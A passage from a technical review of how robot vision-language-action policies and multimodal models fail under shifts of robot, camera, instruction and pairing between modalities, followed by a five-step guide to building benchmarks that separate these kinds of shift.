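Zha and colleagues ran the stricter test, using one setup from the training data, DROID, and three that were not in it: a Franka arm with a new gripper and wrist camera, a six-jointed YAM arm and a seven-jointed Kinova arm. Each robot attempted two tasks 20 times each, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. LAP-3B succeeded in more than half of the trials on the unseen robots, about twice the rate of the best alternative.

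That alternative had the same architecture and training data, but LAP-3B's larger network had learned to describe movements in plain words, such as "move forward 5 cm", instead of in special codes. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the choice of format matters. With 40 trials per robot, the standard error of a 50 per cent success rate is about 8 points, so the result for any one robot is imprecise. Over all 120 trials, though, a difference of about 30 points is well beyond chance. The models' errors in predicting recorded movements on unseen robots differed much less (0.151 against 0.168), so the gap in success would have been hard to predict from this offline measure.

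All the publicly released VLAs in the comparison scored zero on the unseen robots. For most of them, this is weak evidence about how they handle new robots, because they also failed on DROID. The exception is π0.5-DROID, a version of the widely used π0.5 model fine-tuned on the DROID setup. It did as well as LAP-3B on DROID but failed on the other three setups, so its failure can be attributed to the change of robot.

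Training on more varied robots also helps. *OXE-AugE* (2025) augments recorded data with additional robots, and simulated success on held-out robots rose with the number added. *OmniAct* (2026) also reports that more training robots improved performance on held-out robots in simulation. It gives the policy a graph of the robot's mechanical structure, which helped only slightly on most robots but appeared to help much more on one far from the training data. The coverage view therefore holds for robots that resemble those in training, but a very different robot may need an explicit description of its structure.

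In all these tests, a drop in score can come from the arm, the cameras or the scene. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated test that separates these causes better. The model trains on one robot and controls three others, with the same camera positions, starting hand positions, object layouts and random seeds. Only the arm's appearance and mechanics differ. The test scenes are harder than the training scenes, so the new robots' scores should be compared with the original robot's score in the hard scenes. The result would understate the effect of replacing a robot in practice, which usually moves the cameras too. *XEWorld* (2026) applies similar controls to models that predict future video instead of choosing movements.

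### Changing image, instruction and robot state

Experiments on a single robot can show which input changes cause failures. Many use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves household objects. Its standard test is easy because it repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in where the objects start, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they moved the target object further, the success rates of two of three policies dropped to zero, and both policies reached for the place where the object had been in training.

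*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven aspects of LIBERO one at a time. The table gives success rates for three of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% |
| The same, without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% |
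| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% |

A wrist camera made OpenVLA-OFT more robust to movement of the external camera, as the redundancy view predicts, but not to a change in the arm's starting pose.

Broader training data helped mainly with the kinds of change it covered. Fei's group fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations, which included new camera angles but no new starting poses. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, while success from a new starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

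Newer policies have different weaknesses. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reaches 96.2 per cent with changed starting poses but 60.9 per cent with changed cameras. A model in *RoboSeed* (October 2026) scores 60.8 and 65.7 per cent respectively, without extra training. Sensitivity to the starting pose is therefore not an inherent limit of VLAs.

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six changes, with 2,000 trials per pair. Their results allow a comparison of the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses, like the one made earlier for picture and sound. The table uses 97.1 per cent as the success rate with no changes. The last column shows the expected success rate if each change removed a fixed proportion of successes.

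| Changes | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Joint success | Expected from proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and image noise | 37.0 | 46.1 | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| Background and camera | 51.2 | 59.4 | 37.7% | 50.6% |
| Light and camera | 54.8 | 57.5 | 39.7% | 48.4% |
| Camera and image noise | 65.4 | 60.4 | 36.7% | 42.2% |
| Image noise and starting pose | 83.6 | 75.0 | 22.2% | 28.8% |
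| Camera and starting pose | 97.8 | 78.1 | 19.1% | 23.1% |

In percentage points, the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses for seven of the 15 pairs, none of which involves the starting pose. But for camera and starting pose, the separate losses add up to more than the 97.1 points that the model could lose, so the joint loss could not exceed their sum. On the proportional scale, which is equivalent to the one Fei's group uses, all 15 pairs do extra damage. Joint success is 6 to 25 per cent lower than expected, and the group found the difference statistically significant for 12 pairs. On the log-odds scale, no pair does extra damage.

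The evidence for an excess is weaker here than for the audio-visual model discussed earlier, which had an excess on all three scales. The proportional scale is still a sensible choice because a robot has to both locate an object and reach it, and success rates would multiply if the two steps failed independently. The shortfall suggests that the failures are not independent, perhaps because a policy that has misjudged an object's position also needs a more accurate movement to recover. The experiment separates image and robot state only roughly, because five of the six changes affect the scene or its images, and a new starting pose also changes the picture of the arm.

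Xiao and colleagues tested 12 VLAs under combinations of visual, spatial and control changes. The mean score, which measures how much of its undisturbed performance a model keeps, fell from 16.5 with changes from one category to 2.9 with changes from all three. They deliberately selected very damaging combinations, so these figures describe difficult cases and cannot be used to test whether losses are additive. Training π0.5 on a combination of changes raised its score on held-out scenarios by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 points for fine-tuning on Fei's single changes.

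Neither group included the instruction in its combinations. Fei's group left it out because they suspected the good scores with reworded instructions were misleading.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

A policy that ignores its instruction performs just as well when the instruction is reworded. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on LIBERO's Object tasks hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with random letters and obtained nearly the same movements. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same design with instructions.

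In October, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. Unlike the VLAs, FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict future video.

| Setting | Policy | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
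| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% |
| Physical robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% |
| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% |

With the original instructions, all four models had succeeded in at least 98 per cent of simulated trials. The simulated scenes and objects had all occurred in training, and the new instructions mainly changed which request came with which scene. This is therefore close to a pure dependence shift, and success rates fell almost to zero. As in the voice-and-face example, the models relied on a relation in the training data. If each scene always comes with the same request, a model can predict the right movement from the picture alone.

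The policies were still somewhat sensitive to language. A simple classifier could recover the newly requested object from their internal representations. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent on the Object tasks and from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent on the Goal tasks, which share one scene and differ only in the instruction. Fei found the same contrast with reworded instructions. OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0 per cent on Object tasks but 53.2 per cent on Goal tasks, so averaging the two scores makes it harder to see how poorly the model handles new wording when the task depends on the instruction.

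A model can also score well with reworded instructions because it interprets them correctly. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost nothing because a separate planner interprets the instruction, and the part that controls the arm never receives the new wording. The same model dropped to 9.8 per cent when the camera moved. To distinguish a model that interprets the instruction from one that ignores it, a test has to change what the instruction asks for. *InstructMove* (2026) does so in 100 fixed scenes and adds three controls: no instruction, the word "object" alone, and an instruction that names an object missing from the scene.

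*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes a remedy for use while the robot is running, which is to compute the next movement with and without the instruction and amplify the difference. An alternative suggested by the cause is to record several requests in each training scene, so that the picture alone no longer reveals the task.

### Simulated and physical trials

Simulation allows far more trials than physical testing. In their combined tests, Xiao and colleagues ran 12 models on 810 task instances, with 50 trials per model on each instance, for a total of 486,000 trials. Every model started from the same states with the same random seeds. In their main physical study, Gao and colleagues could run only five trials per condition and model. At a true success rate of 50 per cent, five trials give a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is too large to detect a moderate drop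 in performance, though a collapse would still show.

Physical scenes are also hard to repeat exactly. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing policies in pairs, in scenes and tasks that are not fixed in advance. Evaluators at seven institutions ran more than 600 paired episodes with seven policies. These comparisons rank the policies across varied scenes, but they do not test new robots because every institution used the DROID setup.

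Several groups have checked whether simulation gives the same ranking as physical tests. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical scene with a learned video simulator and repeats the *RoboArena* evaluation for eight policies in 100 GPU hours. Its scores correlate with the physical scores at 0.989, and its ranking correlates with the physical ranking at 0.970. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video model correctly ranked eight versions of one policy over 80 combinations of scene and instruction.

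As with the bound of Oh and colleagues, a high correlation does not show that the values themselves are accurate. Nor does a rank correlation reflect how serious a mistake is. The Veo study therefore also uses the mean maximum rank violation,

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{simulation reverses } i \text{ and } j],$$

where $R_i$ is the physical success rate of policy $i$. Suppose three policies succeed 80, 78 and 20 per cent of the time. A simulator that swaps the best two scores 0.013, while one that swaps the last two scores 0.387, although the rank correlation is the same in both cases.

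Some of these checks are less direct than they seem. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports strong agreement, but it first fine-tunes every policy briefly on simulated data, so the policies it simulates differ slightly from those an engineer would deploy. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares simulation with physical robots on a single task with three policies, because scenes are difficult to recreate precisely.

Jiang's table shows that simulated and physical results agree well on the failure to follow instructions, but this agreement is mostly untested for new robots. *RoboArena*, *RoboWorld* and *PolaRiS* all use the DROID arm, and a simulator can rank policies correctly on that arm while misjudging how much each policy's performance would drop on another. Testing this would require running the same policies on a familiar and an unfamiliar robot, both in simulation and physically, and comparing the drops in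 performance.

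## How to build a benchmark that separates the kinds of shift

A new kitchen, patient or robot usually changes several parts of the data at once, so an engineer cannot tell from a drop in accuracy which change caused it. A benchmark can separate the causes if its designers control what changes. The five steps below do this for a model that recognises a speaker's mood from video and sound.

### Step 1: Shift each modality alone and both together

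The benchmark uses the same clips in five conditions: no shift, only the picture shifted, only the sound shifted, both shifted by a common cause, and both shifted independently.

The benchmark should use the same clips for every kind of shift, because separate test sets can differ in difficulty. *FRAMES-VQA* sorts existing sets of questions about images by kind of shift. A model fine-tuned on the standard set, VQA v2, scored 86.29 per cent on held-out questions from that set, 78.90 on a set with reworded questions, and 94.43 on a set with irrelevant objects removed from the images. Removing the objects may have helped a little, but it is more likely that these questions were easier to begin with.

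To simulate a common cause, the designers could give each clip a random amount of rain that sets both the drops on the picture and the noise in the sound. To simulate independent shifts, they would keep the same amounts but shuffle those for the sound among the clips. This changes how picture damage and sound damage are related across clips while keeping the overall amount of each the same.

The comparison matters because a common cause makes both modalities fail on the same clips more often. As the earlier calculation for matched corruptions showed, this adds to the errors of a model that uses one modality as a backup for the other, but it helps a model that needs both.

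With three modalities, the same scheme has at least 12 conditions: one without shift, three with a single shift, and two versions of each of the four ways to shift two or more modalities.

Damaging one modality also changes its relation to the others. If voice and face show the same mood in 90 per cent of clips, and blur makes a random fifth of the faces look like the opposite mood, agreement falls to 74 per cent. A test of dependence alone therefore has to leave every picture and sound unchanged and change only how they are paired.

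### Step 2: Re-pair the modalities

One can change the dependence without altering any recording by giving each voice a face from another clip. The effect depends on where the new face comes from. Let $a$ be the voice, $v$ the face and $y$ the label. If faces move only among clips with the same label, the new distribution is

$$p(y)\,p(a \mid y)\,p(v \mid y),$$

so each modality keeps its link to the label. If faces move among all clips and the label stays with the voice, the distribution is

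$$p(a,y)\,p(v),$$

and the face carries no information about the label.

In the voice-and-face example, the label always matches the voice, and the face agrees with it 90 per cent of the time.

| New face comes from | Voice and face agree | Face reader | Voice reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| a clip with the same label | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| any clip | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| a clip with the opposite label | 10% | 10% | 100% |

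Swapping faces between clips with the same label preserves the correlation between voice and face here, while swapping them among all clips removes it. Half the faces are pleased in every row, so neither marginal changes. Taking some faces from clips with the same label and the rest from clips with the opposite label gives any level of correlation in between. If a proportion $q$ comes from the same label, voice and face agree in a proportion $0.1 + 0.8q$ of clips.

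Researchers have used such swaps to find out which modality a model relies on. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) replaced one modality with that of randomly chosen examples and measured the loss of accuracy. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) pointed out that random swaps mix replacements from the same class with those from other classes, and separated the two. One model it tested had an accuracy of 80.2 per cent on CMU-MOSEI with text and sound. Swapping the text within a class changed this by less than half a point, but swapping it across classes, with the label left unchanged, reduced accuracy to about 32 per cent. Swapping the sound made almost no difference either way, so the model relied on the text.

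Within-label swaps fail when the label describes the relation between the inputs. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hu, Li and Zhou treated the two sentences as modalities, and swapping the second sentence within a class lowered one model's accuracy from 84.9 to about 45 per cent. But the old label is often wrong after a swap, because two sentences from different pairs rarely contradict each other, even if each contradicted its original partner. The same problem affects sarcasm detection and questions about images. In these tasks, either someone has to label the new pairs, or the benchmark has to treat "these inputs do not belong together" as the correct response.

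Re-paired clips can also be unrealistic, with lips out of step with the words or an old man's voice coming from a girl. Swapping only between speakers of similar age and sex reduces the problem, and the within-label swap serves as a control for the rest. Suppose a model scores 92 per cent on the original clips, 85 after within-label swaps and 60 after swaps among all clips. If both kinds of swap produce equally unrealistic clips, that lack of realism and the loss of finer relations, such as lip movement, account for about 7 points of the drop, and the broken link between face and label accounts for about 25.

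The alternative is to select real clips. Out of 10,000 clips with the training proportions, 500 show a pleased voice with an annoyed face and 500 show the reverse. Adding 500 of each matching kind gives 2,000 natural clips in which voice and face are unrelated. Someone must label the faces separately from the mood, and mismatched clips may be harder for other reasons. VQA-CE, one of the sets in *FRAMES-VQA*, consists of real questions selected because common shortcuts give the wrong answer. The model that scored 86.29 per cent on VQA v2 scored 71.73 per cent on VQA-CE.

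### Step 3: Hold out pairings as well as conditions

A model may fail at dusk in traffic because it has never seen dusk, or because it has seen dusk only in quiet streets. To separate these explanations, the designers film speakers in three kinds of light and three kinds of background noise, which gives nine combinations. They then train on six and hold out three:

| | Quiet | Music | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
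| Daylight | held out | training | training |
| Lamp | training | held out | training |
| Dusk | training | training | held out |

Each light and each noise makes up a third of both the training and the test data. Only the pairings are new, so this is a pure dependence shift in the recording conditions. For comparison, a second split holds out all three combinations with dusk. It also leaves six combinations for training, so the number of examples stays the same, but dusk no longer appears in training.

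Some combinations are harder than others, so the designers should compare a model's accuracy on the same combination when it is familiar and when it is new. They can do this by moving the held-out cells one column to the right, and then once more, which gives three splits in which each combination is new once and familiar twice. The test speakers should be absent from training in every split, so that the model can't recognise them.

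### The case of VQA-CP

The best-known benchmark with held-out pairings, from *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017), shows both the strength of the idea and how it can go wrong. Agrawal and colleagues suspected that models answering questions about images mostly guessed from the question. In the usual datasets, a model could do well by answering "white" to any question about colour. Each type of question had the same common answers in the test data as in the training data, so the scores did not reveal the guessing.

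VQA-CP v2 merges the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and groups them by type (the first few words) and answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white". Each group goes entirely into either the training or the test data. The procedure also chooses training groups that contain as many of the test words as possible, and 99 per cent of the content words in the test questions also occur in the training questions. A model may therefore have seen "What color" questions and the answer "black" in training, but never together. The relation between question and answer changes between training and test, while the right answer to a given question about a given image should not.

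The winner of a 2016 visual question answering competition dropped from 59.71 per cent accuracy on VQA v2 to 36.33 per cent on VQA-CP v2. On the yes-or-no questions in VQA-CP v2, it scored 41.01 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. A model that saw only the question dropped from 43.01 to 15.95 per cent. The competition winner ranked first on both datasets, but the second and third models swapped places.

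Many researchers then developed methods for VQA-CP, and scores rose. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that much of this progress came from knowing how the test was built. Since each group of questions went entirely into either the training or the test data, answers common in training for a type of question were rare in the test data, and the reverse. They wrote a program that ignored the image, looked up the type of question and guessed at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83.25 per cent on yes-or-no questions, while the best published method in their comparison scored 72.78. They also took an ordinary trained model and always rejected its first choice, which raised its score on yes-or-no questions from 42.98 to 82.44 per cent but lowered it from 79.45 to 44.12 on questions distributed as in training.

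Two evaluation practices hid the problem. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings on the test set. They also measured performance on ordinary data by retraining the method on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and reversing them has less effect. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both ordinary and shifted data, and suggest that future benchmarks include several types and strengths of shift.

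The re-pairing in step 2 can meet that requirement. A model that always predicts the opposite of the face scores 90 per cent when face and voice agree in 10 per cent of examples, but only 10 per cent when they agree in 90 per cent, as in training. If the benchmark tests at 90, 50 and 10 per cent agreement, only a model that follows the voice does well at all three levels.

The shift in VQA-CP also depends on the training data. In *FRAMES-VQA*, the model trained on VQA v2 scored 86.21 per cent on the VQA-CP test questions, almost the same as on VQA v2. These questions come from the merged VQA v2 data, so they were not shifted for this model, and it had already seen many of them in training. *FRAMES-VQA* nevertheless lists them as an answer shift.

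### Step 4: Choose and compare models fairly

Researchers should choose settings without using the test conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. One rule is to use held-out examples from the training domains, but this favours models that exploit the relations found there. Another is to leave out each training domain in turn and choose the settings with the best average performance on the omitted domains. In the design above, this means leaving out each of the six training combinations, so the settings have to work on new pairings, though not on the test pairings. If researchers also report results with settings chosen on the test domain, they should label them as such and limit the number of tries. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 tries per algorithm and did not allow early stopping based on test-domain results.

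The benchmark should compare a new method with three reference points. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), tuned as carefully as the new method, shows whether the method helps. The best single-modality model shows whether fusion helps. An oracle trained on the same number of examples, taken from other recordings made under the test conditions, estimates the attainable accuracy.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, propose a further baseline that removes interactions from a trained model $f$. For text $t_i$ and image $v_j$, it replaces the model's score with

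$$\operatorname*{mean}_k f(t_i, v_k) + \operatorname*{mean}_k f(t_k, v_j) - \operatorname*{mean}_{k,l} f(t_k, v_l).$$

The first term averages over all images and the second over all texts, so the result is a text score plus an image score. Using this sum often reduced accuracy little or not at all on seven tasks with images and text, even for models that had outperformed simpler ones. If the same happens on a new benchmark, the task probably does not test whether models combine modalities. A model without interactions can still be harmed by dependence shift, as the face reader is.

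A benchmark should report results for each combination of condition and label, because an average can hide a failure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that mixing different kinds of test examples can make harmful shortcuts look rare (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). Pretraining can undermine a comparison if the encoder has learned from data similar to the test set. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore recommends using encoders trained without labels or from scratch, and testing on several domains. Few developers would train a multimodal model from scratch, so a practical compromise is to use the same encoders for every method and record the test clips after the pretraining data were collected.

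### How many examples the test needs

For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent examples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 70 per cent accuracy, 100 examples give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/100}$, or 4.6 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point requires $0.21/0.01^2 = 2{,}100$ examples.

The interaction between two shifts combines four accuracies, so its error is larger. If each condition uses separate clips and all four accuracies are near 70 per cent, a standard error of 1 percentage point requires 8,400 clips per condition. Using the same clips in every condition reduces the error, because a clip that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the others. If the results for the same clip have a correlation of 0.5 between any two conditions, 4,200 clips are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same kind of pairing for comparing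 two models.

Clips from the same person are not independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one from the formula that assumes independence. Suppose 2,100 clips come from 21 people, 100 from each, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$ times as large, and the standard error is 3.3 points instead of 1. With 420 people and five clips from each, the standard error is 1.2 points. The same applies to places. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points between kitchens, an estimate of average accuracy in new kitchens based on three kitchens has a standard error of 3.5 points, however many clips come from each.

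Small groups bias the worst-group score downward. If a model's true accuracy is 70 per cent in all nine combinations and each has 100 independent test clips, the lowest of the nine scores will be about 63 per cent on average. A benchmark that reports the worst-group score therefore needs enough clips in every group to keep this bias small.

Training adds further variation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new data splits, randomly chosen hyperparameters and starting weights, so their error bars also include chance variation from the hyperparameter search.

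### Step 5: Check which part of the distribution changed

Designers may intend one kind of shift and produce another. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined this for tables of census and traffic data. Its benchmark, WHYSHIFT, compares places and years, for instance by training on incomes in California and testing in Puerto Rico. In 87.2 per cent of the 169 pairs of training and test data with accuracy drops of more than 8 points, a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ accounted for more than half the drop (the paper's introduction gives 80 per cent).

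Their method compares training data $P$ and test data $Q$ on inputs that are common in both. It defines a shared distribution

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

and estimates it with a classifier that tells training inputs from test inputs. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's error rate on input $x$ under the training rule from input to label, and $R_Q(x)$ its error rate under the test rule. The total increase in error then splits into three parts:

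$$\big(\mathbb{E}_s R_P - \mathbb{E}_P R_P\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_s R_Q - \mathbb{E}_s R_P\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q R_Q - \mathbb{E}_s R_Q\big).$$

The middle part compares the two rules on the same inputs, so it measures the change in $P(Y \mid X)$. The other two parts come from changes in the inputs.

For multimodal data, it helps to run this calculation once with all modalities as the input and once with each alone. For example, the face reader's error rises from 10 to 50 per cent when faces become unrelated to voices. With voice and face as the input, the error on the shared distribution is 20.6 per cent under either rule. The three parts are 10.6, 0 and 29.4 points, so the whole increase comes from changed inputs. With the face alone as the input, the distribution of faces has not changed, so all 40 points fall into the middle part. Together, these results identify a dependence shift.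 A large middle part with both modalities as the input would mean that the label's meaning had changed or that an important variable was missing.

Liu and colleagues expect changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ to be rarer for images and text, because a picture or sentence usually contains most of what determines its label. That is plausible for a photograph of a dog, but less so for a heart rate without the patient's age. The method also needs overlap between the two input distributions. A classifier can often tell two cameras apart perfectly from raw pixels, which leaves no shared inputs to compare. One can compare an encoder's representations instead, but the result then depends on which information the encoder keeps.

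A simpler check is to include a model that should fail. For example, if a model trained on faces alone loses no accuracy when the faces become unrelated to the voices, the test does not contain the intended shift. Many benchmarks might fail this check. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that in many popular ones, ERM does best and models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher accuracy under shift because the misleading relations in the datasets do not change in a harmful way. In WHYSHIFT, the link between the two accuracies was weak where $P(Y \mid X)$ had changed. Across models, ordinary accuracy explained 4 to 51 per cent of the variation in accuracy under shift in the five examples dominated by such changes, compared with 84 per cent in an artificial shift of ages.

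### Corrupted data and natural data

Artificial corruption gives the clearest evidence about causes, because the same clip appears with and without it and the label stays the same. It gives weaker evidence about how a model will perform in use, because designers choose the corruptions and developers who know them can add them to the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make this point about a dataset of rotated digits, where training on rotated images would defeat the purpose of the dataset. With natural domains, developers can legitimately use such prior knowledge because they would also have it in practice.

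Natural shifts have realistic strengths and combinations, but their effects are hard to separate because a new hospital brings new scanners, patients and labelling habits together. VQA-CP is a compromise between natural and artificial shifts. Its questions and images are real, but its reversal of answers between training and test would rarely occur in use. Another compromise is to record each session with two cameras and two microphones at once. Pairing the video from either camera with the audio from either microphone makes it possible to change the camera, the microphone, both or neither, while keeping the same people and events and adding no artificial noise. This method works for changes of equipment, but not for changes in how people behave.

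A benchmark should contain both corrupted clips and natural data, so that developers can check whether methods rank in the same order on each. If a method helps only on the corrupted clips, the natural data are the better guide.

### Existing benchmarks

No major multimodal benchmark covers all five steps.

| Benchmark | Shifts alone and together | Re-pairing | New pairings | Selection and reporting | Check of what changed |
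|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maharana and colleagues | Partly, without unrelated corruptions | No | No | Partly | Known from the construction |
| Dong and colleagues | Partly, with corrupted and missing modalities | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Zhan and colleagues | Partly, with missing modalities | No | No | Partly | Partly, with CMRS |
| *FRAMES-VQA* | Partly, with different questions for each shift | No | No | Partly | Partly, inputs only |
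| Agrawal and colleagues (VQA-CP) | No | No | Yes, question type and answer | Partly, no validation set | Partly, answers by question type |

Dong's group comes closest to following the fourth step. It validates on the training domains, uses three seeds, and includes ERM and an oracle. Zhan's group set the strength of its domain techniques on the kitchen data after comparing average accuracy on the three kitchen tasks, which appear to be the test tasks. Accuracy changed little over a wide range of strengths, so this choice probably had only a small effect on the results.

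Robotics research has gone further on the first two steps. Fei's group tested six changes one at a time and in all 15 pairs, and Jiang's group in effect changed which instructions went with which scenes.

The design takes a lot of compute but is feasible. The grid of lights and noises has nine splits, three with new pairings and six with a new light or noise. Suppose a team compares ERM, two single-modality models and one new method. For each method and split, the team tries 11 settings on each of six validation combinations, then trains a final model, and it repeats everything three times. That takes $4 \times 9 \times (11 \times 6 + 1) \times 3 = 7{,}236$ training runs, not counting the oracle. Dong's group trained slightly more networks, 7,402.
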